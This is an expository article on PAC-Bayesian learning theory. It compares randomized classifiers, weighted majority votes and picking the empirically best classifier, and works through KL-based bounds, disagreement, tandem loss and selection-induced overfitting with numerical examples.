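# Randomized Classifiers, Majority Votes and Overfitting in PAC-Bayesian Learning

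## What are a randomized classifier, a weighted majority vote and a best single classifier?

PAC-Bayesian learning is a branch of statistical learning theory that studies prediction rules built from many classifiers. A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, for example "pass" or "fail" to a student's homework grades. A learner that has tried different algorithms, settings or subsets of the data often ends up with many classifiers and only a noisy estimate of how good each one is. The learner can then keep the classifier that looks best, pick one at random for each prediction, or let all of them vote. PAC-Bayesian theory gives a guarantee for the random pick, and the guarantee improves as the learner spreads the probability over more classifiers. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees that hold with high probability whatever process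 generates the data.

### The setting

The learner has a set of labelled examples, each pairing an input x with its correct label y. The theory assumes that these pairs come independently from one fixed but unknown distribution, and that future inputs will come from the same one. The measure of prediction error is zero-one error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. It counts all mistakes equally, even though some are worse than others. For example, a fire alarm that misses a fire and one that rings when there is no fire both count as one error.

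The true error of a classifier h, written L(h), is the probability that h mislabels a new input. The learner cannot observe L(h), but can measure the validation error L̂(h), the share of mistakes that h makes on n labelled points that were not used to train it. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, likens the validation points to flips of a biased coin that comes up "mistake" with probability L(h). Under this model, a classifier with a true error of 0.20 will have a validation error between 0.16 and 0.24 roughly two times in three on 100 validation points. With 1,000 points, the range narrows to about 0.19 to 0.21.

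The classifiers form a finite set of m members. In *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound* (2016; conference version 2017), Thiemann, Igel and colleagues build such a set by training each classifier on its own random draw of r labelled points and validating it on the rest. With this construction, n − r replaces n in every formula below, where n is the size of the whole sample.

The prior π and the posterior ρ are distributions over the members. The learner fixes the prior before seeing the validation data, usually giving each of the m members the same weight, 1/m. It chooses the posterior afterwards, normally giving more weight to members that made fewer mistakes.

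### Three ways to predict

The empirically best classifier is the member of the set with the lowest validation error. The learner selects it once and uses it for every later prediction. Its true error L(h) may not be the lowest in the set, because validation errors are noisy.

A randomized classifier works from the posterior. For each new input x, the learner draws a member h with probability ρ(h) and returns h(x). Its true error is the weighted average of the members' true errors:

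E_ρ[L(h)] = Σ ρ(h) L(h), summed over the m members.

A randomized classifier is also called a Gibbs classifier. It draws a member at random for each prediction, so it can give the same input different labels on two occasions, as Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015) point out in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*. If a learner instead draws one member and keeps it, the result is a single deterministic classifier, and an unlucky draw may leave its error well above the average. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) treats guarantees for that case separately, under the name "disintegrated" bounds.

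The weighted majority vote uses the same posterior without any chance element. For an input x, it adds up the weights of the members that predict each label and returns the label with the largest total:

MV_ρ(x) = the label y that maximizes Σ ρ(h) over the members with h(x) = y.

Many papers allow a tie to be broken in any way, while Germain and colleagues count it as an error. The vote adds up labels and ignores how confident each member is. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, distinguishes it from the rule that averages the members' numerical scores and then converts the average into a label. Seeger calls this score-averaging rule the "Bayes classifier", while Germain and colleagues use that name for the vote.

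*PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) compares the same three options, calling them model selection, stochastic model selection and model averaging. McAllester's intuition was that averaging should do better than the random draw, but proving a better guarantee for it was then an open problem.

### An example with ten inputs

Suppose there are ten equally likely inputs, two possible labels and three classifiers, A, B and C, with posterior weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A misclassifies inputs 1 and 2, B misclassifies inputs 2 and 3, and C misclassifies inputs 4, 5 and 6. Their true errors are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30.

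| Input | Members that err | Weight on the wrong label | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.40 | right |
| 2 | A and B | 0.75 | wrong |
| 3 | B | 0.35 | right |
| 4, 5, 6 | C | 0.25 each | right |
| 7 to 10 | none | 0 | right |

The best member has an error rate of 0.20. The randomized classifier has an error rate of 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.225. The vote is wrong only on input 2, so its error rate is 0.10, half that of the best member.

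The third column explains the gap. For each input, the weight on the wrong label is the probability that the randomized classifier errs there, so averaging the column over the ten inputs gives 0.225 again. The majority vote always errs when that weight is above one half and never errs when it is below. This lowers the error here because the members mostly err on different inputs, and only input 2 has more than half the weight on the wrong label.

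The randomized classifier's true error is the posterior-weighted average of its members' true errors, so it can never be lower than that of the best member. The two are equal only when all the posterior weight is on members that tie for the lowest true error. The majority vote can have a lower true error than every member, because its predictions may differ from those of any single member. When members err on the same examples, the vote can do worse than the randomized classifier, but its true error is never more than twice as high.

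In this example, C improves the vote even though it is the weakest member. If the learner dropped C and split the weight between A and B, say 0.55 to 0.45, the randomized classifier's error would fall from 0.225 to 0.20. The vote's error would rise from 0.10 to 0.20, because A would then hold more than half of the weight and decide every input alone. In a set of any size, a member that holds more than half of the posterior mass decides every vote.

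A randomized classifier cannot have a lower true error than its best member, but a learner does not know which member that is. If C happened to make the fewest errors on the validation points, the learner would pick C, whose true error is 0.30, and a randomized classifier with the weights above would do clearly better. Whether randomizing is better than picking the empirically best classifier depends on how often the learner would pick the wrong one, and on how much worse that classifier is.

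### Measuring how far the weights have moved

PAC-Bayesian theory measures the distance between the posterior and the prior by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(h) ln(ρ(h)/π(h)).

KL(ρ‖π) is the average, under the posterior ρ, of the logarithm of the ratio of each member's posterior weight to its prior weight. It is zero when the posterior equals the prior and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the posterior puts weight on a member that had none under the prior. KL(ρ‖π) and KL(π‖ρ) generally differ, so it is not a distance in the geometric sense.

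Entropy measures how widely the posterior is spread, without reference to any prior:

H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(h) ln ρ(h).

A posterior with all its weight on one member has zero entropy, and one with equal weights on all m members has the maximum entropy, ln m. With a uniform prior, the KL divergence is ln m minus the entropy. The weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 have an entropy of about 1.08, close to the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so their KL divergence from the uniform prior is about 0.02. Moving all the weight to member A would raise the divergence to about 1.10.

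### The PAC-Bayes-kl inequality

The central result can now be stated. Fix a prior π before seeing the validation data, and choose a tolerance δ between 0 and 1, such as 0.05. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the data, the following holds for all posteriors ρ simultaneously:

kl(E_ρ[L̂(h)] ‖ E_ρ[L(h)]) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

The lower-case kl on the left is the KL divergence between two biased coins, kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). In the bound, p is the randomized classifier's average validation error and q is its true error. The left side therefore measures how far apart the two errors are, and the right side limits that gap. On the right, KL(ρ‖π) measures how far the weights moved from π to ρ in response to the data. The term ln(2√n/δ) grows as the allowed probability of failure δ shrinks, and it is present even if the weights don't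 move. Both terms are divided by n, so their contributions shrink as validation data accumulate.

To get a bound on the true error, the learner looks for the largest value of E_ρ[L(h)] that still satisfies the inequality, which a computer finds by simple search. A looser form is easier to read:

E_ρ[L(h)] ≤ E_ρ[L̂(h)] + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

With 1,000 validation points and δ = 0.05, the KL term for the three members above is 0.02 and the confidence term is 7.14. If their weighted average validation error is also 0.225, the inequality bounds the randomized classifier's true error at about 0.277, and the looser form bounds it at 0.285.

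The bound is useful in practice largely because it holds for all posteriors at once. The learner can study the validation errors, try any number of weightings and choose the one with the lowest bound, and the guarantee still holds for that choice. Seldin's proof shows why the bound needs no correction for this search. For any single member, exp(n · kl(L̂(h)‖L(h))) has an expected value of at most 2√n. The prior does not depend on the data, so the prior-weighted average of this quantity over the members also has an expected value of at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ, so the average is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The argument so far does not involve the posterior, and the remaining steps are deterministic, so they apply to every posterior. They use the change-of-measure inequality: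 for any function f of the members, the average of f under ρ is at most KL(ρ‖π) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under π. Setting f to n · kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) and using the convexity of kl completes the proof.

This type of result goes back to McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998), which built on earlier remarks by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson. In 2002, Seeger gave McAllester's theorem a simpler proof and the form with the two coins. The factor 2√n comes from a later lemma by Andreas Maurer.

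The guarantee covers only the randomized classifier. To deploy the vote or one fixed member, a learner needs a further step that relates that rule's error to the randomized classifier's average error. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) calls such a step a derandomization bound.

### A posterior that need not be Bayesian

PAC-Bayesian learning takes the terms "prior" and "posterior" from Bayesian statistics but uses them differently. A Bayesian prior expresses beliefs about which hypotheses are true, and Bayes' rule then fixes the posterior by multiplying the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the data under each hypothesis. In the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality, the prior is a device for the proof, and a badly chosen one makes the bound loose but not false. The posterior can be any distribution over the hypotheses, including the Bayesian posterior, so the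 inequality also gives guarantees for Bayesian methods. However, Seldin notes that a different posterior typically has the lowest bound. Thiemann and colleagues, for instance, use weights that fall exponentially with the number of validation mistakes, at a rate chosen to minimize the bound. These weights depend on the errors that the user cares about, whereas a Bayesian posterior depends on a probability model of the data.

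### The 2017 observation

Thiemann and colleagues applied this scheme to eight public datasets, with support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin) as members, and compared the three rules in an appendix. The randomized classifier performed close to the empirically best member, and the majority vote was slightly but not significantly better than the randomized classifier. They added that spreading the posterior mass over several classifiers tightens the bound and reduces the risk of overfitting, which means selecting a rule that does better on the available data than it will on new data. They wrote that the "randomized classifier makes learning with large m safer". They measured the similarity of the errors, but the claim about safety rests more on the bound, because the comparison used only the largest value of m for each dataset.

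## How different can the error of the random draw and of the vote be?

Thiemann and colleagues found almost the same error for the randomized classifier and the majority vote, but the two errors are not always close. If a randomized classifier errs on 10% of inputs, a majority vote with the same members and weights may err on none or on nearly 20%, depending on how many members err on the same inputs.

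### The weight on the wrong label

For an example with input x and correct label y, let W be the total posterior weight of the members that mislabel it:

W(x, y) = Σ ρ(h), summed over the members with h(x) ≠ y.

In the ten-input example above, W is the column headed "Weight on the wrong label". As in that example, the randomized classifier's true error is the mean of W, E[W]. With two labels and no ties, the vote's true error is P(W > 1/2). Taking the vote amounts to rounding W to 0 or 1 on each labelled example before averaging.

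The vote rounds W to 0 or 1 on each input, which can lower or raise the error. *How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble in which 75% of the members always predict label 1 and 25% always predict label 2. If label 1 is always correct, W is 0.25 on every input, so the randomized classifier has an error of 0.25 and the vote has an error of 0. If label 2 is always correct, W is 0.75 on every input, so the randomized classifier has an error of 0.75 and the vote has an error of 1. If each label is correct half the time, both have an error of 0.5.

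With three or more labels, the vote can be right even when W is above one half, because the wrong members may split among several labels. For example, if the correct label has 40% of the weight and two wrong labels have 30% each, W is 0.60 but the correct label wins. The vote can still be wrong only when W is at least one half, so P(W ≥ 1/2) is an upper bound on its error.

### The factor of two

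Whenever the vote errs, W is at least one half, so 2W is at least 1. Whenever the vote is right, its error on that example is 0, and 2W cannot be lower than that. On every example, therefore, the vote's error is at most 2W, and averaging over the examples gives

vote error ≤ 2 E[W].

This is Markov's inequality applied to W with a threshold of one half. It can give a weak guarantee for the vote. In the earlier example with 1,000 validation points, the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality bounded the randomized classifier's error by 0.277. Doubling that gives a bound of 0.554 for the vote, higher than the 0.5 error expected from guessing at random between two labels.

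The factor is two because each example has one correct label. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which an input can have up to ℓ correct labels, as when a theorem has several valid proofs. The factor then becomes ℓ + 1, because the correct members may split their votes among several labels. If a wrong label wins with weight w, each correct label has at most weight w, so the correct labels together have at most ℓ times the weight of the wrong ones. The vote can therefore err when the wrong members have only 1/(ℓ + 1) of the total weight.

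The factor can also be much smaller than two. Suppose that whenever the vote errs, at least 90% of the weight is on the wrong label. Then the randomized classifier's error, E[W], is at least 0.9 times the vote's error, so the vote's error is at most about 1.11 times the randomized classifier's.

### A vote that is almost twice as bad

The worst case arises when the wrong members have just over half the weight. Suppose there are 101 members with equal weights, and 51 of them are wrong on each input in a region of probability 0.2, while all 101 are right everywhere else. Inside the region, the wrong members' weight W is 51/101, so the vote is always wrong there and its error is 0.20. The randomized classifier's error is 0.2 × 51/101, or about 0.101.

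With a finite number of equally weighted members, the ratio stays below two. If the number of members m is odd, the vote is wrong only when at least (m + 1)/2 of them are wrong, so its error is at most 2m/(m + 1) times the randomized classifier's. That factor is 1.5 for three members and 1.98 for 101.

The 51 wrong members may be the same ones throughout the region. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a construction of this kind, in which slightly under half of the members are perfect and the rest all fail on the same inputs. Or the wrong members may vary across the region, so that each of the 101 members is wrong on an equal share of it. Every member then has an error of about 0.101, and the vote's error is almost twice that.

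If the same mistakes are spread over a slightly larger region, of probability 0.204, with 50 wrong members on each input instead of 51, the vote's error falls from 0.20 to 0. The randomized classifier's error is still 0.101.

Such cases look contrived. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) describes the factor of two as loose in most real situations, where the vote usually does better than the random draw. Random forests, which are votes over many decision trees, are a familiar example.

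### How disagreement limits the gap

With two labels, the gap between the rules on a single example is easy to write down. Where the vote is right, its error is 0 and the randomized classifier errs with probability W, which is below one half. Where the vote is wrong, its error is 1 and the randomized classifier's is W, so the vote is worse by 1 − W, which is also below one half. In both cases the difference is min(W, 1 − W), the weight of the members on the losing side. Averaging over all examples gives

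|vote error − E[W]| ≤ E[min(W, 1 − W)].

The gap between the two errors can be smaller than the bound because the vote's gains on some examples cancel its losses on others. In the ten-input example, the vote gains a total of 1.50 on inputs 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and loses 0.25 on input 2. The net gain of 1.25, divided by ten inputs, gives a gap of 0.125. The bound adds the gains and losses together, which gives 1.75 divided by ten, or 0.175.

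Disagreement gives a simpler limit. Two members drawn independently from ρ give different labels when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens with probability 2W(1 − W). Since the larger of W and 1 − W is at least one half, 2W(1 − W) is at least as large as min(W, 1 − W). Therefore

|vote error − E[W]| ≤ E[min(W, 1 − W)] ≤ disagreement.

In the ten-input example, the disagreement is about 0.244. If two draws from a posterior disagree on 2% of inputs, the errors of the random draw and the vote differ by at most two percentage points, however many members the set has. So near-agreement among the members with most of the weight is enough to explain a near-tie like the one Thiemann and colleagues saw.

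The limit also holds with more than two labels. Theisen and colleagues prove that the randomized classifier's error exceeds the vote's by at most the disagreement, and the same reasoning gives the same limit on how far the vote's error can exceed the randomized classifier's. The vote and a randomly drawn member can differ in error only on inputs where they predict different labels. The probability that they do is one minus the weight of the winning label, which is never more than the disagreement.

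This limit is informative only when the disagreement is smaller than the average error E[W]. The factor-of-two bound already places the vote's error between 0 and 2E[W], so it can't differ from the average error by more than E[W]. For this reason, Theisen and colleagues track the ratio of disagreement to average error and expect voting to help little when the ratio is below one. Accurate classifiers also can't disagree often. Germain and colleagues show that with two labels, the disagreement is at most 2E[W](1 − E[W]), which is 0.095 when the average error is 0.05.

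A large disagreement allows the errors of the random draw and the vote to differ, but it does not determine which rule is better. In the example with 101 members, the disagreement is 0.100 when 51 members are wrong on each input of the region and 0.102 when 50 are wrong. The vote's error is 0.20 in the first case and 0 in the second.

To rule out the bad case, Theisen and colleagues introduce a condition they call competence. It requires that, for every t from 0 to 1/2, W falls between t and 1/2 at least as often as it falls between 1/2 and 1 − t. The correct label must therefore win narrowly at least as often as it loses narrowly, however one defines "narrowly". The vote's gains over the randomized classifier are then at least as large as its losses, so its error is never higher. The ensemble with 51 wrong members violates the condition, because W is often just above one half and never just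 below it. On held-out data, the condition held for nearly all the ensembles they tested, with slight violations on two small language datasets.

### When a few members hold most of the weight

If one member has more than half of the posterior mass, it decides every vote, but the randomized classifier still draws the other members some of the time. For example, if a member with a weight of 0.6 has an error of 0.10 and the others have an average error of 0.20, the vote's error is 0.10 and the randomized classifier's is 0.14.

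A group of members that together hold more than half of the mass can also decide the vote, because any label they all predict wins, whatever the other members predict. The vote's error therefore differs from the error of any member of the group by at most the probability that the group is not unanimous. If three members hold 60% of the mass and all agree on 98% of inputs, the vote's error is within two percentage points of each of theirs, even if a thousand other members share the remaining 40%. The half-mass count, the smallest number of members that together hold 50% of the mass, is worth measuring because three members may in practice decide a vote over a thousand classifiers.

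### Tandem loss

The average error does not show whether members make the same mistakes. A natural measure of this is the probability that two members drawn independently from the posterior are both wrong on the same input. Masegosa and colleagues call this the tandem loss, while earlier PAC-Bayesian papers call it the joint error. On a given example, each draw is wrong with probability W, so both are wrong with probability W², and the tandem loss is E[W²].

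With two labels, there is a simple relation between tandem loss, average error and disagreement:

tandem loss = average error − ½ × disagreement.

On any example, W² = W − W(1 − W). The probability that the two draws disagree is 2W(1 − W), so W² equals W minus half of that probability. Averaging over the examples proves the identity. In the ten-input example, the average error is 0.225 and the disagreement is 0.2435, so the tandem loss is 0.225 − 0.12175 = 0.10325.

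With more than two labels, two members can both be wrong and still disagree, for instance when one labels a cat as a dog and the other labels it as a fox. Such pairs add to the disagreement without lowering the tandem loss, so the tandem loss is at least as large as the right-hand side.

The identity implies that more disagreement at a fixed tandem loss means a higher average error, which makes the randomized classifier worse, as *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) points out. When the average error is fixed instead, more disagreement lowers the tandem loss, so members share fewer mistakes, and this tends to help the vote. A learner can estimate disagreement from unlabelled inputs, so the identity is also useful when labels are scarce.

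The tandem loss does not determine the vote's error either. Kim and colleagues define the polarization of an ensemble as P(W > 1/2) divided by the tandem loss, a ratio that ranges from 0 to 4. It is about 3.9 when 51 of the 101 members are wrong on each input of the region and 0 when 50 are wrong. Second-order bounds on the vote's error start from the upper limit of 4.

### Identical, disjoint and independent errors

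The table compares four ensembles with two labels and equal weights. Every member has a true error of 0.30, so the randomized classifier's error is 0.30 in every row.

| Ensemble | Disagreement | Tandem loss | Vote error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical members | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 members that never err on the same input | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 21 members with independent errors | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.026 |
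| 101 members, 51 wrong on each input in a region of probability 0.594 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.594 |

If all members make identical predictions, W is always 0 or 1, so rounding it changes nothing. The randomized classifier, the vote and every member then have the same error, and the tandem loss equals the average error. Changing the weights or adding more copies does not change the error.

If the members' errors are disjoint, at most one member is wrong on any input. With three or more equally weighted members, W is at most one third, so the vote is always right. Masegosa and colleagues work out the case where each of M members errs on its own 1/M of the inputs. The randomized classifier's error is then 1/M and the tandem loss is 1/M². The vote can also be perfect when errors overlap, as long as the wrong members hold less than half of the weight on every input. Germain and colleagues point out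 that the vote can be perfect while the randomized classifier's error is close to one half. For example, if exactly 50 of 101 equally weighted members are wrong on each input, the vote is always right and the randomized classifier's error is about 0.495.

Independent errors lie between these extremes. If each of M members errs with probability p, independently of the others, the number of wrong members follows a binomial distribution. With three members, the vote errs when two or three are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For p = 0.30, that is 0.216. With 21 members, the vote errs when at least 11 are wrong, which has probability about 0.026. The randomized classifier's error stays at 0.30 for any number of members.

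This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, and it works only if the members are better than chance. If 21 independent members each err with probability 0.6, the vote's error is about 0.83.

Germain and colleagues also give a bound for independent members. With equal weights and an average error R below one half, the vote's error is at most 1/(M(1 − 2R)²). For 21 members at 0.30, this is about 0.30, more than ten times the exact error. However, the same argument works whenever the errors of distinct members are, on average over pairs, not positively correlated, which is a much weaker condition than independence.

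In practice errors are usually positively correlated, because some inputs are hard for every member. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a simple model of this for ensembles of language models. Each member has a normally distributed score on each input and errs when the score falls below a threshold. The members' scores share a common factor, which can be thought of as how easy the input is. Given this factor, the members err independently, so in a very large ensemble W approaches a value that depends only on the factor. The vote errs on the inputs for which this value is above one half, and adding members does not help with them.

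The vote's error therefore has a floor above zero whenever the correlation is positive, and this floor falls to zero as the correlation does. If each member's error is 0.30 and the scores have a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives a floor of about 0.12. With a correlation of 0.5, the floor is about 0.23, so even an unlimited number of members removes less than a quarter of the randomized classifier's error.

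### Voting with only some of the members

In *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, Bax (2021) considers a rule that draws an odd number of members at random for each input and takes their majority vote. Drawing one member gives the randomized classifier with equal weights, and drawing all of them gives the full vote. Bax shows that any number of voters can be best, depending on how many members are wrong on each input.

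Adding voters lowers the error on inputs where W is below one half and raises it on inputs where W is above one half. Suppose 30 of 101 members are wrong on half of the inputs and 51 are wrong on the other half. The error is about 0.40 with one voter, about 0.27 with 21 voters, and 0.50 with all 101. With 21 voters, the vote is almost always right on the first half of the inputs and wrong only about half the time on the second half, where the vote of all 101 is always wrong.

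## Why does picking the best of many classifiers overfit?

The random draw and the vote both need weights, and a learner has only noisy validation errors to choose them from. The simplest choice, hard selection, puts all the weight on the classifier with the lowest validation error. That classifier is probably better than most, but its low error is probably also partly due to luck, and the effect of luck tends to grow with the number of classifiers compared.

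Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by giving every candidate one trial shot. If many candidates are poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by accident and be chosen over a good one.

### How lucky is the luckiest member?

Suppose that 150 members all have a true error of 0.20, and that the learner validates each on a separate set of 138 points. A member makes 27.6 mistakes on average and has about a 0.65% chance of making 16 or fewer, so we expect about one of the 150 to do so. The empirically best member therefore appears to have an error of about 0.11, although its true error is 0.20.

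With 2,000 members and 1,900 validation points each, the winner's validation error is about 0.17. More members means more chances for one to get a low error by luck, but each member's validation error varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.009 instead of 0.034.

McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, estimate this effect with a formula that Blom published in 1960. If m equally good candidates have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the best of them will look better than it is by about

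σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2m)),

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. The multiplier is 2.71 for 150 members and 3.48 for 2,000, which gives apparent errors of 0.108 and 0.168. It grows slowly, from about 1.6 for ten members to 2.6 for a hundred and 3.3 for a thousand.

### Why similar members overfit less

In these examples every member has its own luck, but in practice a learner usually validates all members on the same points, or on sets that overlap heavily. In Thiemann and colleagues' construction, any two members share on average a fraction (n − r)/n of their validation points. If the points happen to be easy, all validation errors fall together. This shared luck averages to zero over many validation sets, whichever member is picked, so only differences in luck between members create a bias.

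Shared points reduce the differences only if the members tend to err on the same points. Suppose that there are two labels, that all members have the true error p, and that any two of them disagree with probability d. The validation errors of two members can differ only because of the points on which they disagree, so the variance of the difference is d/n. For independent errors it would be 2p(1 − p)/n. The gap between the winner's true and apparent error therefore shrinks by a factor of about

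√(d / (2p(1 − p))).

With p = 0.20 and d = 0.08, the factor is one half, and the best of 150 members appears to have an error rate of about 0.16 instead of 0.11. If all members are identical, the factor is zero and there is no bias.

### The union bound

A learner can allow for the winner's luck without knowing the members' true errors. For a single member fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the validation error is too low by ε or more:

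P(L(h) ≥ L̂(h) + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The inequality does not apply directly to the winner, because the learner used the validation data to choose it. The union bound avoids this problem by covering all the members at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that any of the m members looks better than it is by ε or more is at most m exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every member satisfies

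L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √(ln(m/δ) / (2n)).

The winner is one of the members, so the bound holds for it too. With δ = 0.05, the square-root penalty is 0.17 for 150 members and 138 points, and 0.053 for 2,000 members and 1,900 points. The bounds on the winner's true error are about 0.28 and 0.22, both above the actual 0.20.

For a large set, ln m dominates ln(1/δ), so the penalty grows like √(ln m / n). Squaring the number of members from 150 to 22,500 raises the penalty only from 0.17 to 0.22. The PAC-Bayes-kl inequality has the same ln m term when the posterior puts all its weight on one member, and a smaller term when the posterior is spread over several members.

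The union bound adds up the members' probabilities of failure as if no two members could fail together. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) tightens the bound for members that err on similar inputs. If one model's validation error is accurate, a second model that errs on nearly the same inputs is unlikely to have a validation error far from its true error, so it adds little to the total. The paper compares 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 50,000 validation images. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their errors had been independent. The plain union bound guarantees, with 95% probability, that about 257,000 models with typical accuracy will all have validation errors within one percentage point of their true errors. Using the similarities raised that number about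 fourfold. The penalty changes much less, because it depends on m only through its logarithm.

Both bounds assume the learner fixes the set of members before seeing any validation results. If it designs new members in response to earlier results, the bias can be much larger. Mania and colleagues note that one such simple strategy, similar to combining selected models into an ensemble, can produce a bias of order √(m/n), without the logarithm.

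### Optimism and excess error

When the learner picks the member with the lowest validation error from 150 equally good members, the winner's validation error is about 0.09 lower than its true error. This gap is the optimism. The excess error, the amount by which the winner's true error exceeds that of the best member, is zero because all the members are equally good.

Excess error arises when some members are better than others and the learner picks a worse one. The table shows average results for four sets of members, again with 138 separate validation points for each member.

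| Members | Winner's validation error | Winner's true error | Optimism | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 at 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 5 at 0.15 and 145 at 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 5 at 0.15 and 1,995 at 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 67 at 0.15 and 1,933 at 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

With five good members among 150, the learner picks a good one about half the time. If 1,850 mediocre members are added, it picks a good one only about one time in eight. If the share of good members instead stays at one in thirty as the set grows, it picks a good one about three times in four. In that case, the larger set makes the observed error more optimistic but gives a better classifier. Scheffer (1999), in *Error Estimation and Model Selection*, warns that a larger set makes the chosen classifier's observed error less trustworthy but doesn't necessarily raise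 its true error.

With 1,900 validation points per member instead of 138, the learner picks one of the five good members out of 150 almost every time, and the optimism falls to about 0.01.

McLatchie and Vehtari simulated 100 data points in which only one predictor had any real effect, fitted linear models with one predictor each, and kept the model with the best cross-validation score. The optimism was large and grew with the number of candidates, but the excess error was negligible however strong the real effect was. When the effect was weak, choosing the wrong model added little error because the models predicted about equally well.

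An example from Seldin shows how large the optimism and the excess error can get. A learner wants to predict from student ID numbers whether a student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, and the learner sees the birthdays of n of them. The set contains all 2²ⁿ possible rules. The learner can pick a rule that fits the sample perfectly, but its predictions are no better than guesses for the students outside the sample, who make up at least half. Its expected error is therefore at least 0.25. The set also contains a perfect rule, so the optimism and the excess error are both at least 0.25. Here ln m grows in proportion to n, so the union bound's penalty never falls below 0.83, however many students the learner sees.

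The union bound also limits excess error. Suppose every validation error is within ε of the true error, where ε = √(ln(2m/δ) / (2n)). The winner's true error is then at most ε above its validation error. Its validation error is no higher than the best member's, which is at most ε above the best member's true error. The excess error is therefore at most 2ε. This limit is 0.11 for 2,000 members and 1,900 points, and 0.36 for 150 members and 138 points, far above the excess errors in the table.

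The remedies also differ. A fresh set of labelled points gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's true error, but the winner stays the same. Seldin adds that a test set stops being fresh once the learner uses it to choose between models, whatever it is called. *BRIDGE* (2026) lists three ways to reduce the bias: nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection on different parts of the data; post-selection inference, which corrects for how the learner made the choice; and cross-fitting, which uses separate data to choose and to judge. It notes that nested cross-validation estimates the performance of the selection procedure, not of the final model.

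### The case for hard selection

There is still a good argument for picking the winner. Suppose that before validation the learner has no reason to expect any member to be better than another. Formally, the true errors are exchangeable, meaning that swapping those of any two members leaves the joint probability unchanged. Suppose also that each member has n validation points and that the validation noise is independent between members.

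Now take two members, one of which made j more mistakes than the other, and any two possible true errors a < b. Before validation, it was equally likely that the first member had error a and the second b, or the reverse. The validation results favour giving the lower error to the member with fewer mistakes, by odds of

[b(1 − a) / (a(1 − b))]ʲ to 1.

This factor is above one for every pair of values. For a = 0.15 and b = 0.20, each one-mistake difference multiplies the odds by about 1.42. Expected true error therefore rises with validation error, so no member has a lower expected true error than the empirically best one.

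The randomized classifier's expected true error is an average of the members' true errors, so under these premises it can't be lower than the winner's either, although spreading the posterior may improve the bound. This argument does not cover the majority vote.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option that looks best is on average worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Their remedy, quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is to combine the estimates with a prior and rank the options by their posterior means. In the set with five good members among 150, a member with 16 mistakes has a validation error of 0.12 but only about a 36% chance of being good, so its expected true error is about 0.18. If the members are exchangeable and their noise is independent, the correction lowers the learner's expectations but doesn't change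 the ranking.

### When the winner is not the best choice

The learner may have reason to expect some members to be better than others. If it expects simple rules to do better than complex ones, a simple member may have a lower expected true error than a complex one that made slightly fewer mistakes. Seldin's Occam's razor bound builds such expectations into the union bound. It replaces ln(m/δ) with ln(1/(π(h)δ)), so members with a larger prior weight π(h) get a smaller penalty. For decision trees, Seldin gives each depth a share of the total weight and divides it equally among the trees of that depth. There are 4 trees of depth one and 65,536 of depth four. With 1,000 validation points and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.094 for a tree of depth four and 0.054 for a tree of depth one. The deeper tree must therefore have a validation error at least four percentage points lower to get the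 better bound. This preference helps only if simple trees tend to predict better on the problem.

The argument also fails when members have unequal amounts of validation data. A member with 3 mistakes on 20 points has a lower validation error than one with 320 mistakes on 2,000 points, but the first result is much weaker evidence.

The noise may also be correlated. Suppose that the five good members in the earlier set make identical predictions, while the 145 mediocre ones err independently. On a typical validation set, the good members all make 21 mistakes. The luckiest mediocre member makes about 16 and is almost always selected. About half of the members with exactly 21 mistakes are good, so picking one of those at random would give an expected true error of about 0.175, compared with 0.20 for the selected member. The learner could exploit this only if it knew or could estimate how the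 members' errors were related.

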